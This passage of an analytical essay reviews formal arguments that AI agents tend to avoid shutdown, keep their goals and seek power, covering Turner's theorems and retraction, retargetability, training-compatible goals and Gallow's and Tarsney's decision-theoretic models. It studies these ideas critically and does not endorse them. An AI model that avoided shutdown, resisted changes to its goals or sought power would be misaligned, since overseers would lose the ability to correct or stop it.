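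Turner compared the dispute to the old joke about physicists who model a cow as a sphere, with Ngo objecting that real cows aren't spheres. He argued that someone who starts with a spherical cow and then works out which differences matter will do better than someone who refuses to use the model. Ngo replied that a model isn't useful just because it is simple, and that some simple models, such as behaviourism, leave people understanding less than before. In his version of the joke, the physicist had set the cow's weight to infinity, so the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill but actually predicted that it would swallow the hill. Ngo also objected to treating an optimal policy as skill. For a small MDP, such a policy is a table that lists the best action in every state. He called this a cheat sheet, which resembles skill in very simple cases but is a different thing.

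In his best reply, Turner used the optimum only to rule out some behaviour. He couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, the theorems show that avoiding shutdown serves most goals better. If ordinary people can see this, a superintelligent agent can too, even if it is far from optimal.

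This reply answers the objection that real agents are imperfect, but the theorem then contributes little, because the argument now rests on a fact that is easy to see. Russell makes the same point in a sentence with his coffee robot. The reply does not answer Ngo's other objection, that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it. For instance, training might tend to produce agents that follow rules instead of planning for consequences. A physicist can justify treating a cow as a sphere by estimating how much its true shape would change the answer, but we cannot make such an estimate if the theorem is about reward functions and the agent is pursuing something else.

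Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less influential than it could have been.

None of this required mathematics. Ngo argued from what neural networks are like and how people train them, and LeCun had raised a similar objection in 2019. If anything, the proofs made the mistake easier to sustain, because Turner could work productively on precise problems about optimal policies, but solving them could not show him whether optimal policies were the right thing to study.

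### The note of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed his later argument that reward is not what a trained agent pursues.

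In the note, Turner withdraws much of what he had said about the theorems' importance, but none of the theorems. He was right that a proof about optimal policies for a reward function does not predict what a system trained on that reward will do. But researchers can use the proof for other purposes, such as checking whether Russell's 2019 example depends on a contrived reward, and he gives no reason to think it fails at those.

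In his reply to Ngo, Turner still defended one interpretation, on which he thought the theorems are interesting when applied to agents that use their own utility function to choose between plans. The states in the MDP are then the situations that the agent itself distinguishes when it plans, and the rewards are the values it gives them. The theorems' relevance depends on whether the system really plans this way and how good it is at finding the plans it values most, not on whether the developers' reward function resembles those values. The original theorems assume that the agent always finds the best plan, and the note refers to follow-up work in which Turner dropped that assumption.

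## Theorems for imperfect and trained agents

Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their 2021 theorems from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli attempted this in 2022, as did Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind in 2023. Trained systems posed two separate problems, since they are rarely optimal and may not be pursuing the reward at all.

### Reward as a training signal

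In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to the reward that follows. Textbooks often describe the agent as trying to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that this confuses the signal that shapes the agent with the goal the agent ends up pursuing.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations, so it gets better at recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Turner saw no reason why the robot would seize the button and press it all day if it later worked out what the button does. Nothing in its training has made it want button presses for their own sake, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button more, which clears up no rubbish.

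One opposing argument relies on convergence theorems, which Turner had earlier cited against Ngo. The algorithms they cover repeatedly pass value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. With enough repetition, the agent will pursue the largest reward, however distant. Turner later replied that these guarantees don't apply to real agents, because a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

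Another argument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people don't generally make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only at one place, and the only red object is there, training favours agents that look for red objects as strongly as it favours agents that look for reward.

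The main objection is that some algorithms do plan towards reward. A model-based algorithm predicts the consequences of possible actions, including the reward, and chooses the plan it predicts will earn the most. AlphaZero, for example, is rewarded for winning at chess or Go, and it searches for moves that are likely to win. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. These methods include PPO, which developers have often used to fine-tune language models.

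Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted the claim even for systems that are not built to plan towards reward. He argued that a system that understands the world well will score higher by doing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes replied that a system that already cares about the task might foresee this and avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if reward always differs slightly from any other goal the system might have, since reward-seeking would then keep a small advantage.

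Turner has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. But the gap between the 2021 theorems and the behaviour of trained systems remains unless every trained system seeks reward.

### Retargetable decisions

The 2021 proofs work by swapping rewards so that something other than shutdown becomes the best choice. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli observed that this step requires only a decision procedure whose choice changes in the right way when someone rearranges its parameter, which might be a utility function or a training reward. They call such a procedure retargetable, and it need not be a maximiser.

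They simplify the Pac-Man example so that the player either dies at once or survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set that contains only death, and B the set that contains the cherry and the apple. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, we can find n rearrangements that do the following to every parameter in the orbit that favours A:

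1. Each rearrangement reverses the preference, so that p(B | θ) becomes greater than p(A | θ).
2. Each produces a parameter that is still allowed.
3. No two of them ever produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The theorem is that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. Each parameter that favours A has n partners that favour B, and the third condition ensures that no partner is counted twice. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in the orbit therefore favour B. The theorem also answers whether more ways of swapping rewards imply a stronger tendency, a question Turner and colleagues left open in 2021.

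For example, suppose that death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death in the two orders where death is worth 10, and survival in the other four. We can swap death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's, so n is 2.

Now consider an agent that doesn't look for the best outcome, but picks at random among all those worth at least some threshold. Economists call this satisficing. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable. If death is worth 0, the agent certainly survives. If death is worth 5 or 10, then death and one of the fruits are acceptable, and the agent has an even chance of picking either. The threshold of 3 is Turner and Tadepalli's example, and the same method gives the results for two others:

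| Lowest acceptable value | Orders that favour survival | Ties | Orders that favour death | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival in this example, but at a threshold of 3 the correct figure is one third. The theorem still holds, because no order favours death.

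The average chance of death is the same in every row. These agents look only at how much an outcome is worth, so over all six orders they pick each of the three outcomes equally often. The same is true of an agent that picks an outcome at random and of one that always picks the worst. Lowering the threshold changes how many orders favour survival, but not the average chance of survival.

The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the result to any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes agents that choose better options more often but not always the best, and agents that sample a few options and take the best of them. It also includes a simple kind of quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of its options. Researchers had proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative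 to maximisers. But the result for quantilisers assumes that every option starts out equally likely. It does not cover one that draws its options from what people ordinarily do, which would make some options much more likely than others.

The larger set must also contain copies of the smaller one, as in the 2021 theorems, and not just have more options. Suppose that surviving gives Pac-Man a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 70 per cent chance of the cherry and a 30 per cent chance of the apple, and the other reverses those chances. No relabelling of the outcomes turns certain death into either lottery. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximiser now chooses death in four of the six possible orders. It does so when death is worth 10, and also when death is worth 9, because the better lottery is then worth only 7.

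### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to trained agents using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The game is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Here the parameter is the reward function used in training, and they ask how many reward functions produce an agent that leaves the first room. Retargetability is thus a property of the training process, and the trained agent need not value reward.

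Turner and Tadepalli start with the player's first move, which has five possible actions. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward and that action is "down", swapping its reward with that of any other action makes the other action best. So of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the actions, at least four times as many favour another action as favour "down". Turner and Tadepalli prove the same ratio for a simple learner that tries the actions repeatedly, estimates their rewards and settles on the best.

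But a tendency that comes from rewarding actions can work against survival. If climbing down the ladder were the only way to avoid death, most rewards for actions would lead the player to do something else and die, whereas most rewards for outcomes would lead it to climb down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider retargetability over actions less worrying, though also less useful in practice.

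For outcomes, they first consider a procedure that searches every possible sequence of 1,000 moves and brings about the final screen with the highest reward. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can reach more rooms, scores and combinations of items. If n is the ratio of screens outside to screens inside, rounded down to a whole number, then at least n times as many ways of assigning rewards to screens lead the procedure to leave the room as to stay. They prove this too, but nobody trains agents by exhaustive search.

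The argument about actual reinforcement learning is less formal. The reward at the end of the game is now the total value of the items the player holds, and the parameter is the value of each kind of item. The early deep-learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever the values. That room contains only a key, but a better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if this learner stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. At least as many arrangements of values would then lead it to leave as to stay.

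This step assumes that the learner knows how to fetch the sword and will do so whenever the sword is worth more. By their own account, the learner could also leave and finish with both a sword and a key, so if every item has a positive value, a learner that reliably maximised the reward would always leave. The swap matters only for a learner that sometimes accepts less than the maximum reward, and whether such a learner would respond as they expect depends on its algorithm.

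The remaining steps are conjecture. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable because they explore more of what is possible. They suggest that once reinforcement learning is capable enough, trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world. This depends on what they label speculation, that capable agents will develop internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals.

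### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some goal during training. They represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one developers used to train the agent. They then ask which goals are compatible with the agent's training.

The training-compatible goal set contains the goals for which everything the trained agent does in its training situations is optimal. One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent went to the end instead of to the coin.

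Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the training-compatible goals. The trained agent then faces a new situation where one action shuts it down for certain and the others do not. If there are n states that the agent can reach and keep revisiting often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the share is at least 90 per cent.

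The proof uses Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer optimal, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one.

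The theorem requires several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.
- The discount rate is high enough that at least one state's reward, counted over all the agent's visits, has a total weight above 1.

The rule about negative rewards matters a great deal, because in this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the only alternative is a room where the agent can stay forever, and the discount rate is 0.9. The room's reward then counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal only when its reward is at least ten times the room's, which happens 5 per cent of the time. In the 2021 model, where the agent receives the shutdown reward at every step, the figure would be 50 per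 cent. If both rewards were random numbers between −1 and 0, so that every further step in the room added a penalty, shutdown would be optimal 95 per cent of the time.

The assumption that training picks a goal at random is also very strong. The new states do not overlap with the training states, so any rewards for the new states are compatible with the training. The assumption therefore implies that training teaches the agent nothing about what to value in a new situation. In CoinRun, the agent did carry something over from training, since it kept heading for the end of the level.

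Turner made this objection with another example, a neural network that researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. Most reward functions that fit this training would send the network neither to the cheese nor to the corner in a new maze. But the network tended to go towards the top right and look for cheese once there. Turner had predicted this from what training had reinforced.

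Krakovna replied that the assumption didn't have to predict behaviour in general to predict power-seeking. She expected a system with motives learned from training to seek power to some extent too, because power would help it satisfy many of them. Turner agreed that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions, but thought it less probable if those assumptions are unrealistic. Krakovna's reply is plausible, but it repeats the informal argument that power is useful. It does not support the figure of n/(n + 1), which depends on the random choice.

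### What the assumptions mean for language models

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require the agent to be optimal or even to have a goal, but it does require training to respond in the right way to a rearranged reward. Krakovna and Kramar do not require the agent to pursue the training reward, but they still assume that it acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that Krakovna and Kramar's result replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. This slightly understates the problem, because the result assumes both optimality and compatibility with training.

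Krakovna said that she and Kramar did not intend their result to apply to large language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then usually train them on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. The theorem requires a shutdown request to be a completely new situation for the model. This is unlikely, because the training text contains many descriptions of machines being switched off, and developers can include shutdown requests in the later training. Developers also often penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which the theorem doesn't account for.

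Training may favour some goals over others, but it could either encourage or discourage power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals could behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the resulting reward would strengthen those goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. For instance, if raters reward an assistant for obtaining access to more files because this usually helps, it might come to value access for its own sake. On the other hand, developers can reward a system for accepting correction. The theorem assumes that goals are drawn at random, so it leaves out these influences and can't be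 used to work out which is strongest.

Turner and Tadepalli's condition is closer to how people use language models. The same model can write a poem or debug a program depending on its instructions, so we might treat the instruction as the parameter. But the theorem relies on counting rearrangements of the parameter, and it is unclear what would count as rearranging an instruction. We can rearrange a utility function by swapping the numbers it gives to two outcomes, but a request to debug a program doesn't give each outcome a number.

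The training reward is easier to rearrange. Researchers could train copies of a model with the rewards for two outcomes swapped and check whether the models' behaviour changes accordingly. The swap might fail if the model almost never produces one of the outcomes on its own, because it would have few chances to receive the reward for it. The same problem keeps DQN in the first room. A model's earlier training on text could also make some outcomes much easier to reinforce than others.

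Tarsney argues that results which depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is instrumentally convergent. Two such assumptions are that rewards are non-negative and that the new situation is cut off from training. Thorstad thinks that the theorems in both papers, among others, fail to establish the catastrophic pursuit claim. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

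### Does retargetability explain the tendency better?

Turner and Tadepalli show that building agents to settle for "good enough" doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Someone who read only the 2021 theorems might blame the tendency on maximisation and expect this to work. But a threshold agent in the Pac-Man example survives exactly as often, on average, as a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli found this by examining which assumptions the earlier proof relied on, and saw that it never needed the agent to be optimal. This conceptual gain came more directly from the mathematics than the correction about trade school did.

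Retargetability is not the whole cause, however. An agent that chooses one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also survives two thirds of the time, whatever its utility function. Turner and Tadepalli call it "trivially" retargetable, because no setting of the parameter makes it favour death, so there is nothing to reverse. The same would be true of an agent designed always to survive. Both agents satisfy the formal definition of retargetability even though nobody can redirect them, so the definition is broader than its name suggests.

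Most of the outcomes that the threshold agent, the maximiser and the random chooser can bring about require survival, and none of the three has a built-in preference for death. The random chooser must still be competent. As Turner and Tadepalli explain, driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. A more capable agent can reach more destinations, and if most of the additional ones require it to keep running, the tendency to survive grows. The same explanation covers DQN, which cannot leave the first room whatever its reward.

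It also links the danger to something developers want. The theorem applies to systems that people can direct towards many different outcomes, which is what makes general-purpose systems useful. But if developers can reliably direct a system towards any outcome, they can also direct it towards accepting shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results are not concerning if the system is aligned with human interests, and that we might even want a robot mapmaker to avoid deactivation. Whether retargetability is dangerous in practice therefore depends on how precisely developers can choose the outcome, which the theorem does not address.

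## Power defined in decision theory

The theorems about POWER assume an agent that collects rewards over time. Two philosophers, Gallow (in *Instrumental Divergence*) and Tarsney, do not make that assumption. Both start with an agent that assigns a value to each possible outcome and maximises expected utility, then ask what it would probably choose if we knew almost nothing about those values. They reach different conclusions about survival, mainly because they describe outcomes in different amounts of detail.

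### Desires drawn at random

Gallow represents an agent's final goals by a function that gives a number to each possible world, meaning each way things could turn out. He grants for the sake of argument that if nobody designs an agent's desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw. The draw meets three conditions:

- We expect the agent to value every world equally.
- Its value for a world is as likely to fall a given distance above this expected value as below it.
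- Learning how much it values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

Gallow thinks that in realistic decisions a world includes the choice the agent made. He calls these "grand world" decisions, borrowing loosely from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world" decision, different choices can lead to exactly the same world. In a grand world decision, an agent can care about the choice itself as well as its results. For example, a machine that calculates digits of pi might prefer never to interrupt its calculation, even if pausing to seize resources would produce more digits in the end.

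His first result is that in any one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the agent's values for the worlds. The common expected value cancels out, which leaves a sum of independent quantities that are each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is too. If the only choice is between staying on and being switched off, with nothing to decide afterwards, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

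Biases appear when there are three or more options. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two worlds with equal probability, and another to any of three. If the values the agent assigns to the worlds all follow the same bell curve, the certain act is best 37.5 per cent of the time, the two-world act 32.4 per cent and the three-world act 30.1 per cent. This is because a single value is more likely to be very high or very low than an average of several. For the same reason, the certain act is also the most likely to be the worst. Gallow's illustration gives similar figures of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

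Gallow describes this as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and he sees no reason for it to favour the means on Bostrom's list. A novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by dying. An agent that improves its own intelligence cannot be sure what it will choose afterwards. He also proves that in a grand-world decision with n options, each option has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

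### Keeping desires and keeping choices open

Decisions with several stages produce two more biases. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and can first replace its desires with new ones that would certainly lead it to choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever world it prefers, "kept my desires and got a" or "kept my desires and got b". If it changes them, it gets "changed my desires and got a". When the values it assigns to these three worlds come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3. Gallow claims only that the probability is above 1/2, because his general conditions do not require identical distributions.

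In the small-world version, the agent cares only about getting a or b. Half of all agents prefer b and must keep their desires to get it. The other half get a whether or not they keep their desires, and if they decide by coin toss, the overall probability that an agent keeps its desires is 3/4. Gallow expects the bias to carry over to many other decisions, but not all. For example, an agent that wants to press a certain button has no reason to preserve that desire if pressing the button changes it. He also assumes that the agent judges each world by the desires it has when choosing, so his result doesn't answer the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent may rationally let a goal lapse.

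The same reasoning gives a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of five days. Taking a prize ends the game, and the agent must take the last one if it has refused the others. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other four, so it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This resembles the hub in the earlier example, where an agent could pick the best of several end states.

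Gallow warns that an agent biased in this way need not protect its own life. In one of his cases, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most two rounds, each possible ending is a separate world, and the agent's values are again drawn at random from a bell curve. The agent then plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because playing gives it a chance of a further choice and the draw isn't biased against worlds in which it dies.

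He concludes that we should not give better than even odds to an agent with random desires making choices that promote its survival. This conclusion is about survival in general, and his model does favour staying on in some cases. Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and then choose between two tasks. Being switched off leads to one possible world and staying on leads to two, so if the values it assigns to the three worlds are identically distributed, it stays on with a probability of 2/3. This advantage comes from the later choice and disappears where survival brings no such choice.

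A bias towards an act may not make that act likely. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He therefore thinks the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

### Decision trees and random agents

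Tarsney thinks there is a stronger case for the idea that agents pursue power by default. He models an agent's situation as a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes.

A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, and it may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the final outcomes. The agent's options here are the lotteries available from its position in the tree. With three outcomes, we can draw every possible lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, the centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and the lotteries available from one position form a region.

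The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1. Tarsney represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing these numbers from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is regular, which means that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility assignments, however small the region.
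- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

A "random agent" maximises the expectation of such a utility function and breaks ties at random. The symmetry condition treats rearrangements of a goal equally, as the orbits in Turner and colleagues' theorems do. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the agent's values for different outcomes are independent.

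He then defines precisely what it means for a goal such as power to be convergent. Suppose we have a ranking of positions in decision trees, and an agent must choose between two ranked positions. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, and strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher. It is absolutely convergent if a random agent always chooses the higher position with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

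### Four rankings of power

Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four precise ways and proves how strongly instrumental convergence holds under each resulting ranking.

| Ranking | A position ranks higher than another if | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | its region contains the other region and something more | Strict |
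| Interiority | the other region lies inside its region and nowhere touches the boundary | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | its region contains a relabelled version of the other region and something more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled version of the other region lies inside its region and nowhere touches the boundary | Strict |

With inclusion, an agent in the higher position can get every lottery available in the lower one, so it never does worse than it would in the lower one. For any lottery available only in the higher position, we can draw a straight line in the triangle that separates it from the lower position's whole region. This line corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery is better than everything in that region. The same is true under slightly different utility functions, so by regularity there is a positive probability that a random agent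 has one of them. These agents always choose the higher position, and agents with nothing to gain from it choose either position with equal probability, so the total probability of choosing the higher position is more than a half.

The result is stronger when the smaller region lies in the interior of the larger one, because the larger region then extends beyond it in every direction. An agent can take its favourite lottery in the smaller region, move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and remain within the larger region. Every agent therefore gains from having the larger region, unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. Money would have this effect if it improved an agent's chances of getting what it wanted, whatever that was.

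Few real choices meet either condition, because most actions close off an option that another action would have left open. Tarsney therefore also compares regions after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues looked for copies of one set of options in another. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a region as its relabelled version. Adding lotteries to the relabelled version can't make the agent less likely to prefer it, which proves weak convergence.

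However, the extra lotteries may make no difference. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The lower branch ranks higher because swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. Only agents that would have gone down anyway prefer the extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

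Permuted interiority rules out an even split. Agents that value a low-ranked position and its relabelled version equally strictly prefer the high-ranked position, because the relabelled version lies inside it with room for improvement in every direction. Some agents that slightly prefer the original to the relabelled version also prefer the high-ranked position, and they give it a majority.

Even when most agents choose the position with more power, some may not. Suppose the high-ranked position offers a small region of lotteries around (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the low-ranked position offers only (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). An agent that cares only about the second outcome will choose the position with less power.

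### Why the two accounts differ on survival

A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. Tarsney supposes, "with a modicum of idealization", that it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Inclusion then ranks survival above death. Interiority usually does too, unless the lottery that follows death lies on the boundary of what the agent could achieve alive. For example, if one outcome were certain after the agent's death, that lottery would be a corner of the triangle, and an agent that most wanted that outcome would have no reason to prefer survival.

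The two models can give very different results, even in a small example. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely if the agent dies, but that if it stays alive, it can move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. In Tarsney's model, a random agent survives with a probability of 1, because staying alive lets it improve its prospects slightly and has no downside. Gallow's grand-world model has six worlds, because it counts each outcome separately with the agent alive and with the agent dead, and the agent's values for the six are unrelated. The percentage point then matters little compared with whether the agent prefers the worlds where it is alive or those where it is dead, so it survives with a probability only slightly above a half.

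Gallow is right that an agent might care about its own survival or actions for their own sake. But his independence condition is hard to accept when two worlds differ only in a detail. A machine that wants paperclips would presumably value a million of them about equally whether it was on or off at the end, yet his model treats those two values as unrelated. Tarsney's model suits goals that ignore such details, but it has a weakness: doing nothing may not have the same consequences as death. An idle machine still uses electricity, and its operators may react to it still running.

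Tarsney briefly considers agents with preferences about their own actions and concedes that no goal would then be absolutely convergent, since an agent might dislike seeking power enough to forgo its benefits. But if we know nothing about the agent, it seems as likely to like seeking power as to dislike it, so weak and strict convergence might remain. Convergence does remain in the example with six worlds, although the remaining majority is very small.

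In the Russian roulette case, the safe option guarantees an outcome and playing doesn't, so none of Tarsney's four rankings compares the two, and Gallow and Tarsney don't disagree about the case. *The Veto Variable* accepts that Gallow finds no bias towards survival, but replies that shutdown makes any goal that requires continued operation harder to achieve. That is true, but it doesn't establish how many of an agent's possible goals require continued operation, which was Gallow's question.

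### Is power useful by definition?

If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, it is obviously useful, and no theorem is needed to show this. Gallow remarks that free birthday candles would be just as useful in this sense, yet nobody infers that superintelligent machines will carry them. Tarsney defines power in terms of lotteries rather than the agent's own ends, but he accepts that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary and may seem too trivial to be interesting.

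He first replies that the results also have implications for what agents will give up for power. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads either to a position of greater power or to an outcome it dislikes. If the new position ranks higher by interiority, the agent will take the gamble as long as the risk is small enough. If it ranks higher only by inclusion, some agents will take the gamble and others will refuse any risk.

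Tarsney also replies that his results explain why several of the more specific means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists are useful. Information is one example. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that must pick without looking has a 1/2 chance of winning. If it can look first, it can win for certain, lose for certain, or ignore what it saw and keep its 1/2 chance. Looking therefore adds lotteries and removes none. This is closely related to a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1966, that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it. Real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, but Tarsney thinks his results can still be informative, just as people find Good's theorem informative even though information is almost never free.

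One of Gallow's cases strengthens this reply, although he uses it for a different purpose. A perfect predictor has given an agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand over one paperclip, and nothing otherwise. The agent wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory, so it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is good evidence that it has received the 100. If it is told the prediction first, handing over a paperclip would only leave it with one fewer, so it refuses. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent knows it would respond this way, it would give up 90 paperclips to avoid being told, and would have nine left after handing one over.

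Good's result fails here because what the agent would do with the information affects what it has already received. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases by giving every chance event a fixed probability. Free information is therefore useful under certain conditions, and a theorem that identifies such conditions is not true by definition.

The objection is stronger against what the results assume about particular cases. Tarsney admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that money or energy helps with every goal. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more effort to choose from, and that having more options than others may cause resentment. If these drawbacks change the final outcomes, the longer menu doesn't contain everything on the shorter one, and the ranking by inclusion doesn't apply.

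### Why no complete ranking works

Each of the four rankings leaves many pairs of positions uncompared. A more useful measure would give each position a single number for its power, and agents would always tend towards the higher number. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists if we know nothing about an agent's utility function beyond his three conditions.

The proof compares two branches. With three outcomes, they are:

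- Removal: the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and each of the others has a probability of 1/2.
- Boosting: the agent picks one outcome and raises its probability to 3/5, and each of the others has a probability of 1/5.

An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 gets an expected utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome, but only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 by boosting a good one. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 gets 3/5 by boosting the good outcome, but only 1/2 by removing a bad one.

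If we are almost sure that an agent is easily pleased, but have no idea which outcome it dislikes, we should expect it to choose removal. If we are almost sure that it is hard to please, we should expect it to choose boosting. Both beliefs can satisfy Tarsney's conditions as long as we leave a little probability for every other kind of utility function. A complete ranking has to place one branch at least as high as the other, so its prediction will be wrong under at least one of these beliefs.

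Most agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. If the worst outcome is worth 0, the best 1 and the other x, removal gives an expected utility of (1 + x)/2 and boosting gives (3 + x)/5. Removal is better whenever x is more than 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, then x, measured on this scale, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of agents choose removal. This prediction depends on the distribution we assumed.

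Tarsney considers a plausible measure that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. It takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages these over all the sets. There are eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three outcomes. Removal scores 0.69 and boosting 0.65, but this ranking is wrong for a population of agents that are hard to please.

POWER gives every state a number only once a modeller has chosen a distribution over reward functions, so this result applies to it too. Turner's 2020 counterexample also relied on the shape of the reward distribution, and Tarsney's shows that the shape still matters without discounting or rewards over time. To predict what an agent will do in such cases, we need to know something about how it acquired its goals.

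### Near-absolute power

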